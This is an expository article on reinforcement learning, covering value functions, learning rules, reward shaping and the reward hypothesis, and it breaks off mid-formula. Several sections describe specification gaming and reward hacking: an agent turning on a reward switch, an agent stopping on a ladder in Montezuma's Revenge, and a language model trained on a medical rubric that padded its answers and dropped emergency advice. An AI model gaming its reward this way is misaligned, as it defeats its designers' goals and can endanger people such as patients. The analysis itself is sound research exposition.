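# Reward, Goals and Empowerment in Reinforcement Learning

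## The agent, its environment and the sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent, such as a game-playing program or the controller of a robot, chooses an action, its environment responds, and the agent receives a single number, the reward. Its task is to choose actions that maximize the total reward over time. Engineers have used the method to teach programs backgammon and Go, to control robots, and to continue training large language models after they have learned to predict text.

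In reinforcement learning, a designer can express a goal as a numerical reward. To make a program try to win at chess, for example, the designer can give it +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The best program by this measure is the one with the highest average total reward. The reward hypothesis is the conjecture that every goal can be expressed this way. Other objectives don't require a designer to specify a goal. For example, an agent can try to reach states where its actions have as much influence as possible on what it will observe next. This influence is called its empowerment, and nobody has to decide beforehand which observations are desirable. Both kinds of objective start from the same mathematical description of an agent and its environment.

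### States, actions and policies

Time passes in steps. At step t the environment is in some state, Sₜ, and the agent picks an action, Aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, Sₜ₊₁, and produces a reward, Rₜ₊₁. The move from one state to the next is called a transition. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. The states, the actions, the rewards and the function p together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of choosing action a in state s.

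The examples use a world of five cells. The centre cell, C, has a dead-end cell on each side: N, E, S and W. The agent has the same five actions in every cell: north, east, south, west and stay. From C, the four moves lead to the four outer cells. From an outer cell, the move towards the centre returns the agent to C, and the other three moves run into a wall and leave it where it is. Each step that ends in E earns a reward of 1, even if the agent was already there, and every other step earns 0. Nothing in this world is random, so each probability in p is 0 or 1.

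"Markov" means that the next state and reward may depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to record whatever in the past still matters for the future. In the five-cell world, the agent's position is enough. But if the agent had only a sensor that counted the open sides of its cell, the sensor would read four in C and one in each outer cell, and the agent could not tell E from W. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguishes the state of the world, the observation the agent receives, and the internal state it builds from its observations. The Markov decision process is the special case in which all three are the same.

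A reward evaluates the action that the agent took but does not identify the correct one. If the agent goes north from C, it receives 0 and cannot tell from that number that going east would have earned 1. In supervised learning, each training example includes the correct answer. A reinforcement learning agent has no such answers, so it has to explore, that is, try actions that do not look best on present evidence.

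### The return and the discount factor

An agent that looked only at the next reward would see no point in leaving N, since no single move from there earns anything. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. In the five-cell world it is 0.9, so delaying a reward by one step makes it worth nine tenths as much. An agent that stays in E forever collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

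Murphy explains that discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, in which case an interaction with a γ of 0.9 lasts about ten steps on average.

The discount factor γ can change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose between two round trips of two steps each. The first gives a reward of 1 on the way out and 0 on the way back, and the second gives 0 on the way out and 2 on the way back. The first trip has the larger return when γ is below 0.5, and the second does when γ is above 0.5. A reward function therefore defines a goal only when combined with a discount factor or some other rule for adding up the rewards.

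### Values and the Bellman equation

The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows that policy. Because it depends on the rewards that come after the state, it can differ greatly from the immediate reward for reaching it. For example, a step that ends in C never earns a reward, but C has the same value as E.

The optimal value of a state, v∗(s), is the highest value that any policy can achieve from it. Optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

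v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v∗(s′)]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′ and reward r. The optimal value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from its best action there, plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state. Each state has one such equation. If the number of states is finite and γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution.

For the five-cell world the solution takes only a few lines. Begin with E. Four of the five actions keep the agent there and earn 1, while going west leads to C and earns 0, so

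v∗(E) = max{1 + 0.9 v∗(E), 0.9 v∗(C)}.

Suppose staying is best. Then v∗(E) = 1 + 0.9 v∗(E), which gives 0.1 v∗(E) = 1 and v∗(E) = 10. No policy can do better, because no step gives a reward above 1, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 after discounting.

From C, moving east earns 1 and puts the agent in E, so the move is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. This is again the upper limit, so v∗(C) = 10. This value also confirms the guess about E, since moving from E to C would be worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9.

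From N, no action earns a reward on the first step. The best possible next state is worth 10, and the agent can reach such a state by going south to C, so v∗(N) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Every other action leaves the agent in N and is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. By symmetry, v∗(S) and v∗(W) are also 9. These three cells are worth 1 less than the other two because the agent misses a single reward of 1 on its first step, and the difference would be the same for any γ below 1.

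Values depend on the policy, and a poor policy is a useful comparison. Suppose the agent picks each of its five actions with probability one fifth, wherever it is. The values under this policy satisfy the same kind of equation, with an average over actions in place of the maximum.

| Cell | Value under the random policy | Optimal value | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.00 | 10 | east |
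| E | 4.14 | 10 | any except west |
| N | 1.29 | 9 | south |
| S | 1.29 | 9 | north |
| W | 1.29 | 9 | east |

We can check the entry for C by averaging the values of its five moves. Going east is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.14 = 4.73, staying is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.80, and the other three moves are worth a total of 3.47. The sum is 10, so the average is 2.

Once the optimal values are known, the agent needs to look only one step ahead to act well. It takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, since that value already accounts for all later rewards.

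### Other ways of adding up rewards

The discounted return is one of three common objectives:

- In an episodic task, the interaction breaks up into separate runs, such as games of chess, and the agent maximises the expected sum of rewards up to the end of a run, often without a discount.
- In a discounted continuing task, the interaction has no natural end, and the agent maximises the expected value of Gₜ as defined above.
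- In an average-reward task, the interaction also goes on without end, and the agent maximises the long-run reward per step, with no preference for early rewards over late ones.

The choice of γ matters even in a very small world. Suppose the run ends when the agent reaches E, and γ is 1. An agent that starts in N then has a return of 1 whether it goes straight to E or wanders for a thousand steps first, so the objective does not favour the short route. A designer who wanted speed would have to set γ below 1 or add a penalty for each step.

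Delay also has no effect on the average-reward objective. In the original world, where the run never ends, an agent that left N with a probability of one in a thousand at each step and otherwise acted optimally would still average a reward of 1 per step in the long run.

A policy's average reward per step is closely linked to its discounted values through the visitation distribution, which records how often, on average, the policy puts the agent in each state. The random policy visits all five cells equally often and so earns 0.2 per step. The plain average of its five values in the table is 2, which is 0.2/(1 − 0.9). More generally, when a policy settles into a steady pattern of visits that does not depend on where the agent starts, the average of its discounted values, weighted by those visits, equals its reward per step divided by 1 − γ. Ranking policies by this weighted average therefore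 gives the same order for every γ. The discount factor affects the ranking only when the starting state matters, or when one asks for the best action in each state separately.

### How the reward enters learning

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires knowing the function p and having few enough states to list. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, which is too many. A learning agent instead starts with guesses and corrects them using the transitions it experiences.

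Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, works with action values. The optimal action value of a state and an action is the expected return for an agent that takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. In C it is 10 for east, 9 for staying, and 8.1 for each of the other three moves. The agent keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a). After it takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in S′, it changes one entry:

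Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets, the temporal-difference error, is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes the reward just received.

Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The agent goes east from C and receives 1, so its estimate for that move becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5. Later it goes south from N to C and receives 0. The estimate for south in N still rises, to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225, because the highest estimate in C is now 0.5. In this way, a reward that the agent has received only in E gradually raises the estimates for moves that lead towards E. The estimates stop changing when they reach the optimal values, where the error for going east from C is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

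The estimates converge on the optimal action values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may not meet the first condition. If it starts in W with a table of zeros and settles ties in favour of staying, it will remain in W forever and never discover E. A common remedy is to act at random on a small fraction of steps.

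Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. Give each action in C a numerical preference, and let the agent choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its preference. With all five preferences at 0, every action has a probability of 0.2. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, changes the policy's parameters θ (here the preferences) after each run by the rule

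θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(A | S)

where G is the return that followed the action. The gradient term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the chosen action more likely. For preferences of this kind it is simple to work out. The preference for the chosen action changes by αG times one minus its probability, and the preference for each other action changes by −αG times that action's own probability.

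Suppose a run lasts one step, starting from C, and α is again 0.5. The agent goes east, and G is 1. The preference for east rises by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the other four fall by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 each, so the probability of going east rises from 0.20 to about 0.29. If the agent had gone north, G would have been 0 and the preferences would not have changed.

In practice, subtracting a baseline from G helps. With a baseline such as the average return from that state, which is 0.2 here, a move north counts as worse than average and becomes less likely. The baseline doesn't alter the expected change in the preferences (the preference for east rises by 0.08 per run on average with or without a baseline), but a well-chosen one makes the updates less erratic, which speeds up learning.

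Q-learning uses the reward as part of the target towards which it moves a stored estimate, while REINFORCE uses it to scale the change in the agent's stored preferences. These estimates or preferences determine the agent's later actions. Under both rules, the policy does not take the reward as an input when it selects an action, so if someone switched off the reward after training and stopped all further updates, the agent would keep heading for E as before.

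Some agents hold more information about the reward than this. In model-based reinforcement learning, as Murphy describes it, the agent learns an approximation of the transitions and the reward function, then computes a policy from them. Such an agent has a representation of what earns reward and uses it to plan.

### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

In all of these formulas the reward comes from the environment, which by the usual convention includes anything the agent cannot change at will. The boundary between agent and environment therefore does not follow the surface of a body. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles and eyes, because deciding to move an arm is different from the arm moving. The reward belongs to the environment too, even though a robot's reward is usually computed by a program on its own computer and whatever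 plays the part of reward for an animal arises in its brain.

The computation of the reward is also outside the agent, both for the same reason and because it defines the task. If the agent in the five-cell world could set its own reward, it could give itself 1 on every step in W or any other cell. Each cell would then be worth 10 whatever the agent did, so it would have nothing left to learn.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is set by what the agent can control, not by what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

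For animals, the reward in the equations corresponds to a signal in the nervous system, not to the food or drink that triggers it. Evolution largely fixed which tastes and sensations produce that signal, and an animal cannot decide to find a bitter plant sweet. Experiments in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in the 1980s and early 1990s showed that many dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a reward arrives unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably precedes the reward, the burst moves to the cue, and if the reward then fails to appear, firing drops below its normal rate at about the time the reward was due. This pattern resembles the temporal-difference error much more than the reward. The brain probably has no single reward signal, and the R of the formulas is best taken as a summary of many signals.

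Where to draw the line between agent and environment is partly a matter of convenience. A driver's actions could be turns of the steering wheel, twitches of the muscles, or choices of where to go, and each option gives a different Markov decision process. In Murphy's general picture, the agent computes rewards internally by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, but in his definition of a Markov decision process, the environment sends them. The values and the best policy are the same either way, as long as the agent's actions cannot change the rule that produces the reward.

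That last condition is an assumption of the model, and a physical machine may not meet it. Suppose W contained a switch that the agent turned on by staying there for one step, and that every later step then earned 2, wherever the agent was. A correct description would include the switch's position in the state. With the switch on, every cell would be worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. From C, going west and then staying would earn nothing for two steps and be worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, against 10 for going to E and remaining there. The optimal policy would be to turn on the switch, even if the designer had put the reward in E because the agent was supposed to be there.

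## How a reward function stands for a designer's goal

An agent that turns on the switch in W maximises the reward exactly as the designer wrote it, so the specification is at fault rather than the agent. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. The risk depends on how much of the designer's goal the reward function captures.

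### From a goal to numbers

The goal of chess is easy to express as a reward function. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a chess player cares about every position before the end only as a means to winning. Rewards for the final result capture the whole goal, so the programmer need not decide what a queen is worth. Few goals outside games have such a clear final test, and there may be far too many states for anyone to give each one a number. Designers instead reward something they can measure, or train a program to infer the rewards from people's choices.

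Even a simple reward function fits more than one intention. A designer might reward the robot for being at E because it should be at that spot, or because its charger is there. If someone moves the charger to W, the reward still draws the robot to E, which serves only the first purpose. People's choices are ambiguous in the same way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes it and eats vegetables for her health.

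Conversely, different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose we subtract 10 from the reward for every step that ends in N. The optimal policy doesn't change, because the agent already had reason to leave N at once and never go back. Now suppose a wall closes the passage between C and E, and a new passage opens from N to E. From C, the detour through N is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 without the penalty but 9 − 10 = −1 with it, so the penalised agent does better to stay in C. An observer could not have learned of the penalty by watching an optimal agent in the original world.

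### Changes that keep the optimal policy

Some changes to the rewards don't change the goal. If the designer multiplies every reward by 3, every return triples and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the designer adds 1 to every reward in the five-cell world, where the run never ends, every value rises by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the ranking again stays the same.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best when the agent can end the run. Suppose the run stops as soon as the agent reaches E. From C, going east is worth 1 and avoiding E forever is worth 0. With 0.2 added to every reward, going east is worth 1.2, but avoiding E forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The agent now avoids the cell that the designer wanted it to reach.

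Designers also add rewards on purpose, to guide the agent while it learns. In a large world with one rewarding state, an agent may wander for a long time before it earns anything, and extra rewards for apparent progress can speed things up. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this, which they call reward shaping, without changing the optimal policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

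F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If C has a potential of 1 and the other cells have 0, a move from N to C adds 0.9 to the reward. The move back subtracts 1, but it comes one step later, so discounting reduces the loss to 0.9. The two cancel, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Without the γ in the formula, the agent would gain 1 on the way in and lose a discounted 0.9 on the way out, a net gain of 0.1 on every round trip.

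The potentials cancel in the same way along any path, leaving only that of the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the value of each state by its own potential, whatever the policy. Klassen (2016) shows this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation and rearranging the result into the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, shaping doesn't change which action is best.

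A good potential is an estimate of the optimal value. If the designer could use the optimal values (10 for C and E, 9 for the rest), the best action in each cell would earn 0 and any other action would bring an immediate penalty, such as 0.9 for staying in N, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial value estimates come from the potential makes the same updates as a learner that receives the shaping rewards. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the learner a head start without changing the task.

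Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### When a bonus replaces the goal

Suppose the designer knows that the way to E leads through C, and so gives the agent a bonus of 2 for every step that ends in C. Staying in C is now worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, twice as much as staying in E, so the agent never goes to E.

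| Reward function | Value of C | Value of E | Value of N, S and W | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 9 | go to E and stay |
| Original × 3 | 30 | 30 | 27 | go to E and stay |
| Shaping with potential 1 on C | 9 | 10 | 9 | go to E and stay |
| Plain bonus of 0.5 on C | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | go to E and stay |
| Plain bonus of 2 on C | 20 | 20 | 20 | go to C and stay |

A bonus below 1 doesn't harm the optimal policy here, but the designer has to know the world to find that limit. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. Klassen recounts that they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Brown University (2024) warns students of a similar problem in robot soccer, where rewards for getting the ball can add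 up to more than the reward for scoring.

The safe limit can be very low. Marklund and colleagues study a world with three states: a common state where the agent must usually wait a long time, a stepping stone that gives a reward of -1 per step, and a final state that gives a large reward M and then sends the agent back to wait. Suppose M is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. An agent that repeatedly passes through the stepping stone to the final state receives an average reward of about 1 per step. If a faulty reward function gives 5 at the stepping stone, a twentieth of M, the agent can receive 5 per step by staying there, but its true reward is then -1 per step, the worst possible result.

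Rewards inferred from human choices can contain this fault, because people judge a step partly by where it leads. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps with perfect foresight, but the learning program assumes they consider only immediate rewards, the program ends up treating the value of each state as its reward. Van Roy describes an experiment in which something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on a reward inferred from human judgements climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped.

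### The discount factor as part of the goal

Rewards define a goal only together with a discount factor, γ, and even a small change in γ can reverse a choice. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.2 two steps later. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.972, so the agent takes the immediate reward. With γ at 0.95, the later reward is worth 0.9025 × 1.2 = 1.083, so the agent waits. Multiplying both rewards by the same positive number would not change either choice.

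*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) represents a designer's preferences by a reward function and a discount factor, γ, together. Engineers may lower γ to make learning faster or more stable. This also gives later rewards less weight, so they should check that the agent is not less patient than they are.

### Proxy rewards and hackability

When a designer can't write down the goal exactly, the agent gets a proxy reward instead. One might hope that a roughly correct proxy is safe, in the sense that a policy with a higher proxy return is never worse by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. They call a proxy and a true reward function hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

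J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. Replacing π with π′ then looks like an improvement and does damage.

The plain bonus of 0.5 on C shows how strict the definition is. If the reward with this bonus is the proxy and every run starts in C, a policy that stays in C has a proxy return of 5 and a true return of 0. A policy that goes east with probability 0.2 and north with probability 0.8, and then stays where it is, has a return of 2 under both rewards. Staying in C is therefore better than this second policy under the proxy but worse under the true reward, which makes the pair hackable even though the same policy is optimal for both.

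The result changes if the agent may use only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same cell. Starting from C, it then has five kinds of behaviour to choose from:

| Behaviour | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Go to E and stay | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate between E and C | 5.26 | 7.63 |
| Stay in C | 0 | 5 |
| Alternate between another outer cell and C | 0 | 2.37 |
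| Go to another outer cell and stay | 0 | 0 |

No two rows stand in opposite orders in the two columns, so relative to these policies the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that both findings are general. They assumed finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action (a Markov reward). They considered all policies, including random ones, that choose actions based only on the current state. Across this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds if the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite set of policies, at least two of which differ in how often they visit the states, every reward function is unhackable with respect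 to some other reward function that neither ranks the policies identically nor gives them all the same return.

A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function defines a direction in which returns rise. If two reward functions have different directions, a small step from almost any point can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. When the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, some policy exists at the point that step reaches. A finite set of policies may not include such a policy.

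Even with a finite set of policies, whether a proxy is hackable depends on exactly what it rewards. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

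The definition is strict because it counts any harmful change that exists, even one that training is unlikely to find. It also counts policies that do very well on the true reward and poorly on the proxy. These are seldom a concern, since an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore applies the definition to only two policies, the optimal policy for the repaired proxy and a reference policy. For most proxies, the theorem rules out a guarantee over all policies, so designers have to limit either the policies an agent can reach or how hard it optimises.

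### Low average error and poor policies

Designers who train a reward model, a program that predicts the reward, usually test it by measuring its average error on data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a policy with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a model can reach that level and still lead to a policy with large regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch.

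Both halves of the result appear in the five-cell world. Suppose the reward model is right everywhere except in W, where it predicts 3 instead of 0. If one step in a hundred in the test data ends in W, the average error is 0.03. An agent that optimises the model's predictions goes to W and stays there, for a predicted return of 30 and a true return of 0. The agent would choose W over E only if the model predicted at least 0.9 for W, so an average error below 0.009 on these data would rule out the mistake. But if only one step in a thousand ended in W, predicting 3 there would produce an average error of 0.003, which is below that threshold.

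The problem arises because optimisation itself takes the agent to states that were rare in the data. To limit this, developers often penalise the agent for moving far from an earlier policy, for example when they train language models on human feedback. Fluri and colleagues showed that similar problems persist with such penalties.

### When a wrong objective leads to catastrophe

An agent can have large regret, falling far short of the best policy, and still leave people better off than they were without it. To distinguish this case from disaster, Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The baseline value is the return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the return of a simple course of events unrelated to what the designer wants, such as a city's blocks falling into a random arrangement. They place performance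 on the scale between these two values. In their example, a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed about half the value people had without it.

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a proxy that leaves out some of the things people care about. In their model, when all the things people care about compete for the same resources, an agent that maximises the proxy pushes the omitted ones to their lowest possible levels. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0, and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is x + y but the proxy is x, so the agent ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, and a slight gain if it began with 2 of each.

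Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a mathematical condition under which the damage from maximising a proxy that omits some goods can grow without limit. Neth objects that their theorem proves harm only if the omitted goods can fall low enough, and that their condition excludes any true value with a lower limit. He instead requires that some omitted good is currently above its minimum and that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. Maximising the proxy then leaves the world worse than before, though we can't tell from the argument how soon.

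Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask instead how much information a safe proxy must contain. In their model, the reward depends only on the outcome, and the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then chooses the best policy by the proxy with full knowledge of the environment. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†. This lies between what an agent would achieve by acting in ignorance, which is useless but mostly harmless, and what it would achieve by expertly pursuing an unrelated goal. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

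(1/p) × D(V†, q)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome, averaged over possible environments. The number q is the value of pursuing an unrelated goal plus half the standard deviation of the result. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q, a measure of how different they are.

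The bound can be modest. With V† at 0.5, q at 0.01 and p at one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which any designer could supply. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, the authors suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to list millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable. The warning depends on these magnitudes, which the authors consider plausible but do not measure.

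The theorem also treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another is. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a reward, and argues that the bound stays large. That argument assumes that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group of similar outcomes were as broad as "the power grid keeps working", a capable agent could nearly always reach at least one of them, and the factor 1/p would shrink towards 1.

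The theorem also does not apply if the designer keeps correcting the proxy while the agent works, or if the agent optimises only weakly, so both are possible remedies. Marklund and colleagues proved, under a mild condition, that even a proxy with very little information can improve on acting in ignorance if the agent optimises it weakly enough.

### A measured case

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows a proxy failing in the training of language models for medical advice. During training, a second model checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, and adds up the points. The researchers used this method to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and scored it on two sets of criteria. Coverage is the score on a detailed rubric for each question, the kind of score that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out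 of training, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The proxy and the doctors' criteria thus rank two policies, the untrained and trained models, in opposite orders, as in the definition of a hackable pair. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

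The incentive existed before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Because the reward is a sum of points, a model can make up for a missed decision by adding easy items.

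To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed how they combined them:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

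Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of it. Even the best version stayed well below the untrained model on appropriateness, because points still add up across groups and extra material still earns more of them.

A language model, not a doctor, applied the doctors' criteria, and the tests covered only single replies. When comparing answers without a rubric, the same language model preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of comparisons, and a second language model preferred them in 94%. The same additive method did improve appropriateness by 16 points in creative and other writing tasks, though the researchers could not establish why.

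## Which goals a sum of rewards can express

The rubric for medical answers failed because an answer could earn enough points on easy items to outweigh a missed decision. Different point values might have matched the doctors' judgement better. For some goals, though, no reward function is right, even if the designer knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable.

### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

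In 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by a goal or a purpose "can be well thought of as maximization of the expected value of the cumulative ...". The signal is the reward, and "scalar" means that it is a single number.

*Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, makes the different claim that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, perception, language and social skills develop because they help an agent earn more reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, disputes this claim and quotes the earlier paper's example of an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent may have to learn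 how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and build a corporation.

The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent, while "reward is enough" is about which abilities an agent would develop by pursuing one. Either claim could be true without the other. The pebble reward might lead to all of those abilities even if some other goal had no reward function, and agents might remain narrow specialists even if every goal had one.

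John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if this definition and the reward hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI. Sutton uses the same definition. In an interview AIhub published in 2021, he agreed that it was "not unfair" to summarise his view as saying that an agent that maximises reward in a general enough setting will become generally intelligent.

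### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues wanted to find the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, so they needed a definition of a goal that didn't mention reward. They define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. The notation A ≿ B means that distribution A is at least as good as distribution B. The definition uses distributions because the agent or its environment may behave randomly.

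This definition does not depend on the environment. A designer who doesn't know where the walls are can still prefer histories in which the agent reaches E early. The walls determine which histories are possible. An environment and a policy together produce a distribution over histories of each length n. One policy is at least as good as another if its distribution is at least as good as the other's for every n from some length onwards.

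On the other side of the comparison are a reward r and a discount γ for each step, both of which depend only on the latest observation and action. The expected total after n steps is

Vₙ = E[r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γₙ₋₁rₙ]

where rᵢ and γᵢ belong to step i. The reward and discount express the goal if they rank all policies in the same order as the goal does, again from some length onwards.

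Because the discount can vary from step to step, this formula covers all three usual objectives. A constant discount of 0.9 gives the ordinary discounted return, a discount of 0 ends an episode, and a constant discount of 1 gives the plain total. The plain total can also distinguish between some policies that have the same average reward. In the five-cell world, an agent that leaves N with a probability of one in a thousand at each step has the same long-run average as one that goes straight to E. But its expected total eventually falls about 999 behind, so its policy is worse.

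### The four axioms of expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for rational preferences between gambles. Bowling and colleagues apply them to distributions of histories:

- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
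- **Continuity:** if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u assigns each history a number such that A ≿ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least B's. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary.

These four axioms are enough for a weak version of the reward hypothesis. If the reward for each step is the change in utility from adding that step to the history so far, the intermediate utilities cancel and the rewards sum to the utility of the whole history. But computing such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened since the run began. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires a fifth axiom.

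### The fifth axiom and the Markov Reward Theorem

Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·A mean that step t comes first, followed by a history drawn from A. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires each step t to have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

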